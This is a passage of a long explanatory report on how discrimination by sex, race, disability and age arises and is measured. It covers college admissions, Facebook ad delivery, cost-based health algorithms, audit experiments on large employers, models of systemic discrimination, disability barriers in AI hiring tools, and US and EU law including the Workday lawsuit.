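To find out whether the practice is widespread, Creps compared 377 public and 480 private colleges using data from 2022. Selective private colleges tended to favour men more than less selective ones did. Creps estimates a difference of about five percentage points between a private college that admits 10% of its applicants and one that admits 70%, but this looks too high because it includes only the effect specific to private colleges. The same model has an opposite effect, half as large, that applies to all colleges. Combining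 the two gives 0.6 × (7.8 − 3.9), or about 2.3 points. The same calculation with Creps's 2019 figures gives 2.2 points.

Creps also found that the admission gap favours men more at colleges where women make up a larger share of applicants. Some of this is arithmetic, because the model compares colleges with the same share of women among their students. If two colleges have equally balanced classes, the one with more female applicants will usually have admitted a smaller share of them. Creps acknowledges that data on whole colleges cannot prove discrimination. In 2019, for example, colleges that required test scores favoured men by about two points more than others did, perhaps because men's scores were higher.

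### Political pressure and the use of AI

The preference for men became a political issue in late 2025 because of the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes. The administration was pressing colleges to sign its proposed Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education, which, according to The Nation, lists gender identity among the traits they may not consider "explicitly or implicitly" in admissions. Much of the press coverage warned that men would lose places. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, replied that the same facts would have supported a headline about elite private colleges hurting women.

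Ted Mitchell, president of the American Council on Education, which represents colleges, predicted that without preferences for men the undergraduate population would become 65% female "overnight". That might happen at Brown, but it is not plausible nationally. In Creps's data, women made up 56% of applicants at the average private college. At the average public college, where these preferences are not allowed, women made up 57% of students. Mitchell also expected some colleges to drop the preference out of caution even though it remains legal.

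In May 2026, the US Department of Education opened a Title IX investigation of Smith College, a private women's college, over its admission of transgender women, the law firm Steptoe reports. This dispute is separate but involves the same exemption. Another firm, Archer Law, argues that Title IX's admissions rules do not cover private undergraduate colleges.

The government has also proposed that colleges report more detailed admissions data by race and sex. Kelchen warns that the numbers quickly become too small to be reliable. The Juilliard School admitted 10.6% of men and 7.9% of women from 2,020 applications. If half the applicants were women, admitting 27 more women would have closed the gap. Dividing the applicants further by race, test scores and school grades would leave only a handful of people in some categories.

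There is much less evidence about AI in US admissions. The research on sex and admissions that Creps reviews, published between 1971 and 2025, includes no audit of software that reads or scores applications. Readers also can't tell from admission rates whether a committee or software made the decision. The analysis of Chile's national system comes closest to a gender audit of an admissions algorithm, but that system applies a published formula and does not learn from past decisions.

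If a college that had favoured men for years trained a program on its final admissions decisions, the program could learn the same preference, because its examples would include men admitted with weaker records than women. Deleting the column for sex might not prevent this. Creps cites an analysis of more than 600,000 applications in which recommendation letters for women more often emphasised personal qualities and leadership, while letters for men more often emphasised intellectual promise. A program that used the letters could favour the wording more common in men's letters.

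An auditor could test for this by training one version of the program on the committee's original choices and another on its final list, then comparing how each ranks the same applicants. If women rank lower in the second version, the program has learned to shape the class. The test requires records of individual applicants from both stages, and Creps criticises private colleges for being unwilling to share such data even when it is anonymised.

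## How the causes of unequal outcomes differ between groups

Wang argues against treating racism and sexism as the same problem, partly because men and women live together almost everywhere, whereas Americans of different races often live in separate neighbourhoods. Some research on girls and mathematics compares them with their twin brothers, but researchers who study race can rarely make a similar comparison.

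### Segregation and contact

The observation that the causes of unequal outcomes differ between groups is much older than research on algorithmic fairness. Wang quotes the psychologist Pamela Reid, who thought that boys and girls grow up "intertwined intimately", far more closely than children from different ethnic groups are likely to. Reid warned that generalising too quickly from racism to sexism might not help to solve either. The philosopher Charles Mills likewise rejected the idea that oppression by class, race and gender is essentially alike, which he called the Oppression Symmetry Thesis.

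According to contact theory, good experiences with members of another group reduce prejudice against that group. Wang infers that segregation adds a barrier to reducing racial prejudice, since people have fewer such experiences. Most men, however, have known women well all their lives, so whatever sustains sexism must persist despite a great deal of contact. A college might reduce racial prejudice by housing students of different races together, but housing men and women together would probably not do the same for sexism.

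Some measures of prejudice work for race but not for gender. The Bogardus Social Distance scale asks people how close a relationship they would accept with someone from another group, up to and including marriage. A white man who would never marry a Black woman reveals something about his attitude to race, but a heterosexual man's willingness to marry a woman doesn't reveal whether he thinks women make bad engineers.

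Segregation also affects what an algorithm can learn from an address. Suppose a city has two districts of equal size. One is 80% Black and 20% white, and the other is the reverse. Half the people in each are women. A lender deletes race and sex from its records but keeps the postcode. Guesses about a borrower's race based on the postcode will be right 80% of the time, but guesses about sex will be right only half the time. If the lender charges more in the first district, 80% of Black borrowers and 20% of white borrowers pay the higher price, compared with 50% of both women and men.

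When records lack race, auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which are almost no help in estimating sex.

This difference between the groups is real, but a generic check could detect it. A developer who knew nothing about American housing could try to predict each protected attribute from the remaining columns, and would find that postcode predicts race but not sex. Wang asks only that researchers justify applying a method to a new group, not that every method change. Measures of pay gaps, for example, may work well for any group.

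### An advertisement that fewer women saw

A study of online advertising is a harder case for generic methods, because the gap it measured gave little indication of its cause. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) ran a Facebook advertisement for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They aimed it at all adults in 191 countries. Men saw it 2.53 million times and women 1.98 million times. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with men seeing it 45% more often than women.

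Lambrecht and Tucker tested several explanations. The platform might have learned that women ignored such advertisements, but women clicked on them 0.167% of the times they were shown one, and men 0.131%. Women might have used Facebook less, but they were more active than men. The algorithm might have learned local prejudice, but the gap was no larger in countries where fewer women worked or went to school.

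Lambrecht and Tucker favour an explanation based on price. Each time somebody opens a page, the platform holds an auction between advertisers. Suppose the careers website offers 20 cents for any click, while a shop offers 25 cents for a woman's click and 15 cents for a man's. If everyone is equally likely to click on either ad, women will see the shop's ad and men will see the careers ad. Lambrecht and Tucker found in separate data that showing ads to women did cost more, especially at the ages where the gap was large. At one online retailer, women who clicked were also more likely than men to buy something.

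Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* puts the difference in price at a tiny fraction of a cent, on clicks that cost about 12 cents. The difference was larger on some other platforms. According to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021), a thousand views by men on Twitter cost about 60 cents, and a thousand views by women cost about 70 cents. Women saw the advertisement more often than men on Twitter, so a higher price does not always mean fewer views.

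Another possibility is that Facebook was trying to get equal numbers of clicks from each group. Lambrecht and Tucker reject this because the number of clicks varied a lot by age. However, the totals for men and women were 3,570 and 3,507, so an auditor who compared only clicks would have found almost no difference between the sexes. An algorithm that balanced clicks by sex but not by age could have produced this pattern, although there is no evidence that Facebook had such a policy.

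If the price explanation is right, women missed the advertisement because shops valued their attention more than men's. That cause is particular to women, but finding it took knowledge of advertising markets. Knowing about discrimination against women would not necessarily have led anyone to it, because the obvious explanations were prejudiced programmers and prejudiced societies. Publishing the platform's code would not have helped much, because it would probably have revealed only an algorithm that keeps advertisers' costs down.

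Later research has found that price is one of several causes. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) list three main ones in *Into the Unknown*: competition between advertisers, the platform's predictions of who will find an advertisement relevant, and real differences in how often groups respond. In an earlier experiment they cite, over 80% of the people who saw a bodybuilding advertisement on Facebook were men, probably because the platform predicted that men would find it more relevant.

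Corpus and Koenecke also worked with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google showed the advertisements more often to people it classed as male. The usual remedy is to split the budget into separate campaigns for men and women. Lambrecht and Tucker had tried this on Facebook, but Facebook refused because US law forbids aiming a job advertisement at one sex. Separate campaigns also leave out everyone whose sex Google cannot guess, so Corpus and Koenecke designed a version that included them. It reduced the imbalance and cost less than targeting everyone by sex.

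After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements, Facebook's owner, Meta, began adjusting bids to bring an advertisement's audience closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same advertisements with and without the adjustment. It reduced the imbalance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. Splitting the budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

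Both remedies are generic because they even out the audience whatever made it uneven, but their details depend on the group. Most users tell Meta their sex, but Meta has to estimate their race from surnames and postcodes. For advertisements with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires the imbalance to stay within 10 percentage points in 91.7% of cases for sex, but only 81% for race. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana and Korolova, 2024) shows that errors in such estimates can make an audit miss a real imbalance, and proposes a correction.

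The settlement also counts views instead of people. In the STEM campaign, the women who saw the advertisement tended to see it more times than the men did, so equal numbers of views could mean that fewer women than men saw it.

### Spending as a measure of illness

A well-known case from US health care had a different kind of cause, the choice of what to predict. Cowgill and Tucker cite a 2019 finding by Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan of racial disparities in a commercial program meant to predict patients' health. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of their care instead, which put Black patients at a disadvantage because spending understated how ill they were.

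Suppose a hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost is above $4,500 a year. It spends $5,000 a year on a typical white patient with diabetes and heart disease, but only $4,000 on an equally ill Black patient. If the hospital predicts both costs perfectly, the white patient gets the extra help and the Black patient does not.

An auditor who checked calibration against costs would find nothing wrong, because the Black patients predicted to cost $4,000 do cost $4,000. The auditor would find the problem only by comparing the predictions with a direct measure of illness, such as blood tests or the number of chronic conditions. The problem is measurement error, and knowing that Black patients receive less care would be a good reason to look for it.

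Using costs as a stand-in for health need can produce the opposite error for another group. A healthy woman who gives birth in hospital may have a large bill that year, so a program that predicts costs could treat her as seriously ill. A developer who had learned from the racial case that costs understate need would be wrong to raise her score. Replacing costs with a good measure of health would correct both errors, so the best remedy here may be general even though the errors have different causes.

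### When an average hides discrimination

Discrimination may work against one group almost everywhere, while its direction varies from place to place for another. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found such a difference between race and sex in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, using names that suggested the applicant's race and sex, and recorded whether the employer made contact within 30 days.

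Employers contacted 24% of the applicants. A distinctively Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points compared with a distinctively white one. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The results were consistent with no company favouring Black applicants.

For sex, the average gap was almost exactly zero. This was not because employers ignored it. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the two roughly cancelled out. Two invented companies show how this can happen:

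| | Women contacted | Men contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing chain | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Wholesaler | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Both companies | 500 of 2,000 (25%) | 500 of 2,000 (25%) |

Each company has a gap of 10 points, but the gaps run in opposite directions, so the gap for both together is zero. A man who wants to work in clothing has a real grievance, as does a woman who wants to work in wholesale, and neither benefits from the other's disadvantage. If a regulator tried to address sexism by giving every woman a small advantage, the gap would shrink at the wholesaler and grow at the clothing chain. In the experiment, clothing stores did tend to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men.

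To measure the cancellation, Kline and colleagues estimated how much the gap varies between companies. Some of the observed variation is due to chance. A company that received 500 applications from each sex and contacted 24% of them at random would typically have a gap of about 2.7 points in favor of one sex or the other. Kline and colleagues subtracted this noise from the observed variation. The remaining variation had a standard deviation of 1.9 points for race and 2.7 points for sex, so companies differed more in how they treated women and men than in how they treated Black and white applicants.

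Individual companies that discriminate were easier to identify for race than for gender. Using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%, Kline and colleagues found 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, one that discriminated against men, and none that discriminated against women. They attribute the difference to the larger share of companies that discriminate by race, which makes a given suspicion more likely to be correct. A regulator with a limited budget could therefore act on the results on race much more easily, even though the average company may treat women and men quite differently.

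The average effect of sex can also hide differences by race. A female name raised the chance of contact by 0.7 percentage points for white applicants and lowered it by 0.7 percentage points for Black applicants, so a check for sex discrimination alone would again have found an average effect of zero. Neither effect was clear by itself, but the difference between them was statistically significant.

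Kline and colleagues found all this with a generic method, applying the same formulas to race and sex and getting different results. They could see that some companies favor men and others favor women without a theory of sexism, because they looked at companies separately, as Bickel and colleagues did with departments at Berkeley. Explaining why clothing stores prefer women would take more knowledge of gender. Customers may expect a saleswoman, for instance. The gaps for both race and sex were larger in industries where workers deal with the public, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

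The experiment probably provides little evidence about hiring software. Companies that used different outside providers for their recruitment websites had similar gaps, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms caused the differences between companies. The results still matter for training such software, because a program trained on records from both invented companies might learn no overall preference between men and women, while one trained on a single company's records could learn that company's preference.

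### How earlier discrimination carries over

An experiment with matched applications can detect how an employer treats people whose applications are alike, but not what made real applications differ. Research on lending has the same limitation. According to an article from the business school Chicago Booth, a study of US mortgages from 2018 and 2019 found much less racial discrimination than a study of applications from 1990, but both compared people with similar credit scores. Neither study would have counted discrimination elsewhere that had lowered someone's credit score.

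Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, model both kinds of discrimination. They describe society as a network of decisions, such as a teacher's grade, a job offer or a loan, each of which can change what later decision-makers see. A researcher using the model picks one decision to study, and then which earlier decisions to include.

*Direct discrimination* means that the decision-maker treats two people differently because of their group, although everything else the decision-maker knows about them is the same. *Total discrimination* is the average difference in treatment between people from different groups who were equally qualified when they entered the part of the network under study. *Systemic discrimination* is the difference that would remain if the decision-maker treated both groups by the same rule. It comes from characteristics that earlier discrimination has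 shaped. For any given set of decisions,

total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black school-leavers are equally qualified to be mechanics. They all apply to a garage, which hires 60 of the white applicants and 30 of the Black ones. A few years later, all 200 apply to a car dealership, which prefers people with experience:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
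|---|---|---|
| With experience | 60 | 30 |
| Interviewed, with experience | 30 (50%) | 12 (40%) |
| Without experience | 40 | 70 |
| Interviewed, without experience | 8 (20%) | 7 (10%) |
| Interviewed in total | 38 | 19 |

The total gap is 19 percentage points. If the dealership applied its rule for white applicants to everyone, it would interview half of the 30 experienced Black applicants and a fifth of the other 70, for a total of 15 + 14 = 29. The remaining gap of 38 − 29 = 9 points is systemic, and the other 10 points are direct. An ordinary experiment with matched CVs would detect only the 10 direct points.

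The split shows what each remedy could achieve. Training the dealership's managers to ignore race could remove at most 10 points. Removing the other 9 would require changing how the garage hires or having the dealership give less weight to experience. If the dealership ignored experience, the garage's discrimination would not affect who the dealership interviews.

(When direct discrimination varies with experience, the size of each part depends on whose rule and whose characteristics the calculation uses. The direct effect at Berkeley had the same problem.)

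Bohren and colleagues tested a similar situation by sending fictitious applications to real car-industry companies from the group in which Kline and colleagues had found the largest racial gap. Among applicants without experience, 25.6% of those with white names and 13.2% of those with Black names received a call. Among those with one previous job, the rates were 31% and 27%. Experience therefore raised the rate more for Black applicants, but they were less likely to get any experience.

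Earlier discrimination does the most damage in towns with a moderate number of job openings. Where there are very few openings, few people of either race get experience, and where there are a great many, almost everyone gets some eventually. In a town with the median number of openings (eight), total discrimination was nearly twice as large as direct discrimination. This estimate relies partly on a survey of 107 hiring managers about how often a call leads to an offer.

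For sex, Bohren and colleagues looked at recommendation letters. They gave a language model identical CVs for male and female candidates for STEM jobs and had it write a letter for each. The letters differed in ways that earlier studies had found in real ones. In one example, a man "independently spearheaded" projects, while a woman "reliably developed" software. They then asked 296 hiring managers to rate candidates with one of three sets of documents:

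- a man's name and a letter written for a man
- a woman's name and a letter written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed
- a woman's name and a letter written for a woman

Changing only the name and pronouns made no significant difference. Changing the letter as well lowered the ratings substantially, and managers expected to pay the men with men's letters 21% more than the women with women's letters. Almost all the discrimination in this experiment came through the letters, so a standard test with identical documents would have found almost none.

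A language model wrote the letters, which is an obvious weakness, but real referees seem to do something similar, at least in universities. Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, found that women on the academic job market received fewer letters that praised their ability and more that praised their hard work. But the pattern is not the same everywhere. In the research on US college applications that Creps cites, women's letters more often emphasised leadership.

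### What the model leaves to the researcher

Bohren and colleagues illustrate the choice of which decisions to study with an imaginary study of cancer screening, inspired by a 2023 paper by Obermeyer and two other researchers. In the example, a nurse records each patient's medical history, and a doctor decides whether to recommend a test. Three economists ask whether the doctor's recommendations are discriminatory.

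One economist gives Black and white patients identical files and finds that the doctor recommends the test slightly less often to white patients than to Black patients. Another has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that the doctor recommends the test slightly more often to white patients, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious terms. A third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds that the doctor recommends the test much more often to white patients, because Black patients, whose families have had less contact with doctors, often don't know whether their parents had cancer.

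None of them is mistaken; they disagree about what makes two patients equally qualified for the test. The model makes the choice of definition explicit but doesn't settle it. It also doesn't determine whether to count a woman's own decisions, such as choosing a job with flexible hours because of how she was brought up. Bohren and colleagues describe this as an open debate, and a researcher can include or exclude such decisions.

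The model's form is general. Its two groups are called *b* and *w*, but the equations would be the same if they stood for women and men. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, a 2022 survey, relates the model to wider distinctions in economic theory, and *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) uses it to analyse earnings. The 2024 paper estimates total discrimination against Black workers at $3,740 a year, of which $2,230 is direct and the rest, about 40% of the total, comes from earlier disadvantages.

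This counts against any strong claim that generic research cannot deal with history and social causes. The model covers both, and researchers can use it to estimate how much of a present gap an earlier injustice explains, which a historical account alone cannot provide. They can also use it to show that a plausible cause has little effect. If hiring managers had ignored the wording of recommendation letters, the second experiment would have found no systemic discrimination, no matter how sexist the letters were.

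But a researcher couldn't learn from the equations alone that recommendation letters should be examined. Bohren and colleagues knew to test them because other researchers had spent years studying how people describe women. Without such evidence, a researcher would have to guess which of many earlier decisions to include, and leaving out an important one would make the estimate misleadingly small.

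Bohren and colleagues tested experience only for race and letters only for sex, in different industries, so the two experiments also don't prove that discrimination against Black people and women works through different channels. Letters might disadvantage Black applicants as much as they disadvantage women. Lack of experience might also hold women back in some industries and men in others, since which sex employers favor varies by industry. A woman could then find it easy to build a career in clothing but hard to get started in wholesale. Researchers could test this by sending employers in one industry applications that vary race, sex, experience and the wording of letters, and comparing how much each channel affects each group.

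## Disability, age and legal rules that differ by group

Experiments can compare applicants who differ only in race or sex. This is harder for disability, which covers conditions with little in common, so a single hiring system can disadvantage several disabled applicants for unrelated reasons. *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* (Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues, 2022) and *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021) argue that disability needs a fundamentally different approach from other protected characteristics. Few researchers seem to have followed them, given the count of 8 papers in fifteen years.

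### One hiring system, several barriers

Suppose an employer uses software to score every applicant's CV, timed online test and recorded video interview. Lenders and Oloo retell examples from Buyl and colleagues that show how this can disadvantage applicants in different ways. A blind applicant may need more time than the test allows. An applicant who was ill for two years may do well on the test but lose points for a gap in their CV. An applicant with a speech impairment may have no trouble with the CV or the test but get a low interview score because the software analyses their speech badly. Extra time on the test would help the blind applicant but would not change how the software scores the CV gap or the interview.

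Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, interviewed 19 disabled people in the United States about AI video interviews. They point out that software that scores voices and faces is likely to treat a wheelchair user better than someone with a speech impairment. An autistic participant expected to lose points for avoiding eye contact. Another, who has periods of "brain fog", relies on asking interviewers to clarify their questions, which a recording does not allow. Only nine participants had taken an AI interview, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of problems that can occur than of how common they are.

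Comparing disabled with non-disabled applicants can hide these barriers, as invented results for the employer above show:

| | Applicants | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |
| Blind | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Gap in CV from illness | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Speech impairment | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Other disabilities | 70 | 35 (50%) |
| All disabled applicants | 100 | 41 (41%) |

Since 41 divided by 50 is 0.82, the system satisfies the 80% rule, although 24 of the 30 people who met a barrier failed. A lower pass mark for all disabled applicants would mostly help the 70 who met no barrier. It might still reject a blind applicant who ran out of time halfway through.

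An auditor could compare each disability separately, but the groups would be very small. A fair system that passes half of all applicants would pass three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time, so a low pass rate for people with gaps in their CVs could easily be chance. Rescoring the same CV without the gap, or letting the same person take a similar test without a time limit, would be more informative. These checks work with very few people, but the auditor must already suspect that the gap or the time limit is causing the problem.

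In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 language models choose between candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions picked women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but they picked disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Human employers in earlier experiments gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. In ten before-and-after pairs of models, the training increased all three effects.

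The training data may be the cause. In the one family of models whose data are public, examples that advocated equality were 40% less common for disability than for race. The researchers didn't test whether adding such examples would remove the penalty. Still, they found the difference by applying one test to three axes, which is a success for generic methods. The test measures whether a model treats otherwise identical candidates the same way, but it could not have detected an unfair time limit on an exam because the candidates didn't take one.

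### Reasonable accommodation and disclosure

Identical treatment can put disabled people at a disadvantage. Suppose a test has 40 questions and lasts an hour. A sighted applicant takes a minute and a half per question and finishes. An equally knowledgeable blind applicant, whose software reads each question aloud, takes two minutes per question and answers 30. If both get 90% of their answers right, the sighted applicant scores 36 and the blind applicant scores 27. With 80 minutes, the blind applicant would also score 36.

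The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers to make changes for disabled people, called reasonable accommodations, unless they would cause undue hardship. Guidance from the US Department of Justice (2025) confirms that this duty covers hiring. Buyl and colleagues note that refusing a reasonable accommodation is itself discrimination in EU law. British law also lets employers treat disabled people more favourably than others. Binns and Kirkham explain that it does not allow this for race or sex.

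Which adjustments are reasonable depends on the job. Extra time would be less appropriate if the job required reading quickly under pressure. Many video interviews, however, test things that hardly matter for the work. IHRB's *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* gives the example of an employer who insists that a graduate with sight loss look into a camera she cannot see.

Software could make some adjustments automatically, for instance by ignoring a gap in the CV of someone with a history of illness. Buyl and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the same condition, such as depression, affects people differently, and because the law does not clearly define how much an employer should spend on adjustments. They suggest that the software recommend adjustments to a recruiter, but acknowledge that human intervention is costly and not necessarily better.

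An employer usually has to know that somebody needs an adjustment before making one. Ghosh Dastidar's *The AI will see you now* describes an autistic applicant whose video interview began by asking about disabilities. She feared she wouldn't get the job if she disclosed hers, but if she didn't, she would get no extra time to understand the questions. Some of the people Kameswaran and colleagues interviewed mention their disability on purpose in ordinary interviews to see how the interviewer reacts, but in a recorded interview they can't see a reaction.

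Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, interviewed 17 job seekers and found that some refuse to use certain AI systems. If those who refuse never apply, an audit of the employer's scores will not include them.

An employer can avoid part of the problem by asking what people need instead of what condition they have. It could give 80 minutes to anyone who asks, or to everybody. Like Chile's decision to stop penalising wrong answers, this would be a general remedy for a problem noticed in one group, and it would probably help dyslexic applicants too. It would not work for every adjustment, because a deaf applicant who needs a sign-language interpreter, for example, has to tell somebody in advance.

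### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

Companies have their own reasons not to ask about disability. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, report that corporate lawyers usually advise against collecting sensitive data unless the law requires it. Discovering discrimination without a plan to correct it may also increase a company's legal risk. In the United States, the ADA restricts medical questions during hiring, so an employer that routinely records applicants' sex may know nothing about their disabilities.

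The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives special protection to data on health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, but not to data on sex or age. An auditor can therefore check a hiring program for bias against women under the ordinary rules, but needs a specific legal ground to check it for bias against disabled people. Binns and Kirkham think several such grounds exist, so the law is not a good reason to skip the check. Using disability as an input to a fully automated decision is much harder to justify, because it generally requires the applicant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. An employer may therefore be free to favour a disabled applicant but still need a person to make the decision.

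The EU's AI Act originally gave developers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, limited permission to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 according to The National Law Review, moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to other AI systems and to organisations that use them. Companies must still show that they need the data and that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The amendment does not require anyone to disclose a disability.

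Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) questions whether more disability data would help much. Many disabilities are so rare that even a large dataset contains few examples, and a program may treat those few as outliers. Rarity also makes people easier to identify, and someone's disability, migration background and sexual orientation may together reveal who they are even without a name. This is a strong objection to collecting everyone's medical details in the hope that a program will learn to be fair, but a weaker one to narrower checks, such as recording how long volunteers who use screen readers need for a test.

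### How US law varies by axis

A US employer or public agency that adds a column for group membership to its software faces different rules depending on which characteristic the column records. The Constitution limits what government bodies may do, while private employers mainly have to follow federal statutes.

Wang describes how constitutional tests differ by group. A government program that uses race must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a "compelling" interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. For sex, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an "important" interest and a rule substantially related to it. For age and disability, a rational reason is normally enough. A state agency that gave women extra points for places on an electricians' course might be able to defend the policy by showing that the trade had long excluded women. Extra points for Black applicants would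 be much harder to defend.

| | Test for government use | Main federal employment law | Can an employer's program favour the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Strict scrutiny | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Generally no |
| Sex | Intermediate scrutiny | Title VII and the Equal Pay Act | Generally no |
| Age | Rational reason | Age Discrimination in Employment Act, from age 40 | Yes, older over younger |
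| Disability | Rational reason | ADA | Yes, and it may have to make adjustments |

Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. The separate thresholds that Gans recommends would therefore be illegal in a hiring test if set by race or sex, even if they balanced accuracy and equality well. The ban does not mention age or disability. In 2004, the Supreme Court ruled that the federal age discrimination law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones, though some state laws do.

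The age limit of 40 also affects how to measure bias. Wang criticises a popular test of language models that compares people over 60 with everyone younger. Suppose a program passes 50 of 100 applicants under 40, 30 of 100 aged 40 to 59, and 40 of 100 aged 60 or over. The test would show no gap, because 40% of both groups pass. If the applicants are divided at 40 instead, 50% of the younger group pass and 35% of the older group do.

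The choice of comparison also matters for equal pay. The Equal Pay Act covers sex but not race. It applies to substantially similar jobs, and a woman who sues under it does not have to prove that her employer meant to discriminate. Title VII covers both race and sex and does not require similar jobs. Suppose a warehouse pays 100 packers $18 an hour and 100 drivers $24, and 80 of the packers and 20 of the drivers are women. Women then earn $19.20 on average and men $22.80, but men and women in the same job earn the same. The Equal Pay Act would help the women only if packing and driving count as similar work. Under Title VII, a packer could still sue, but she would have to prove that the company set her pay low because most packers are women. Software that checks pay by race and sex with one formula could easily make the wrong comparison for one of the two.

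In June 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Both had considered race in admissions to get a diverse class. The majority held that courts could not measure goals such as training future leaders, that an advantage for some races was a disadvantage for others, and that the programmes relied on stereotypes and had no end date. Harvard is private, but the same rule applies to it because it accepts federal money.

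A college can therefore no longer use an algorithm that awards points for an applicant's race. The Court did allow colleges to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, provided they credit individual qualities such as courage and do not use essays to get around the ruling. This distinction would be hard to maintain in software that scores essays, because the software could learn to reward signs of an applicant's race without anyone intending it. The ruling did not concern sex, and the Title IX exemption still lets private colleges consider sex in undergraduate admissions.

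### Disparate impact and the Workday case

Hiring software often doesn't use race or age as an input, and any discrimination may be unintentional. Lawsuits over it therefore tend to rely on disparate impact, the legal theory that an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group without a good enough reason. The theory is weaker for age, because an employer can defend a practice by showing that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

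Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the theory of disparate impact. The EEOC had already backed a lawsuit over hiring software, citing guidance that it later deleted. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact in federally funded programmes. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute, so individuals can still sue.

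Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and that every employer rejected him. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group. Workday argued that the age law's ban on disparate impact protects only employees, not job applicants, but Lin rejected this in March 2026, according to HR Dive. In June, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Buyl and colleagues described this barrier four years earlier. Workday denies the claims and says that its tools consider only job qualifications.

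More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. The data it handed over contain no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Workday also says plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

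That last comparison is weak evidence, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employer used. The missing ages are a more serious problem, because showing a disparate impact would normally require comparing how often the software recommends older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. Graduation dates might roughly indicate age, but applicants who worry about age discrimination often leave them out. Lin will hear the motion on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

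### The case for a single standard

Some judges and politicians object to group-specific rules because they let whoever is in power choose which groups to favour. They argue that a common standard would protect everyone, including people whom a list of protected groups would overlook. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that her employer had passed her over for gay colleagues. Lower courts had demanded extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Title VII sets the same standard for every individual.

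Which groups the law protects depends on politics. Wang notes that India's laws protect people from caste discrimination but have no specific safeguards for age, while New Zealand's cover political opinion. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 left out disability, and disabled people waited until 1990 for comparable protection. A 39-year-old rejected by an employer as too old still has no claim under the federal age law. A common standard would avoid such gaps. Common measures can also help, and even Wang thinks that extending standard measures of pay gaps to disability could draw attention to a neglected group.

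But people can agree to apply one standard to everyone and still disagree about what it should be. The blind applicant gets 27 marks under "Give everyone the same test under the same conditions" and 36 under "Remove barriers that are irrelevant to the job, if the cost is reasonable". Both rules apply to everybody, and US law already requires some accommodation for religious and pregnant workers. The second rule is harder to apply without knowing how particular groups are affected, and it gives officials and judges more discretion, which supporters of a single standard want to limit.

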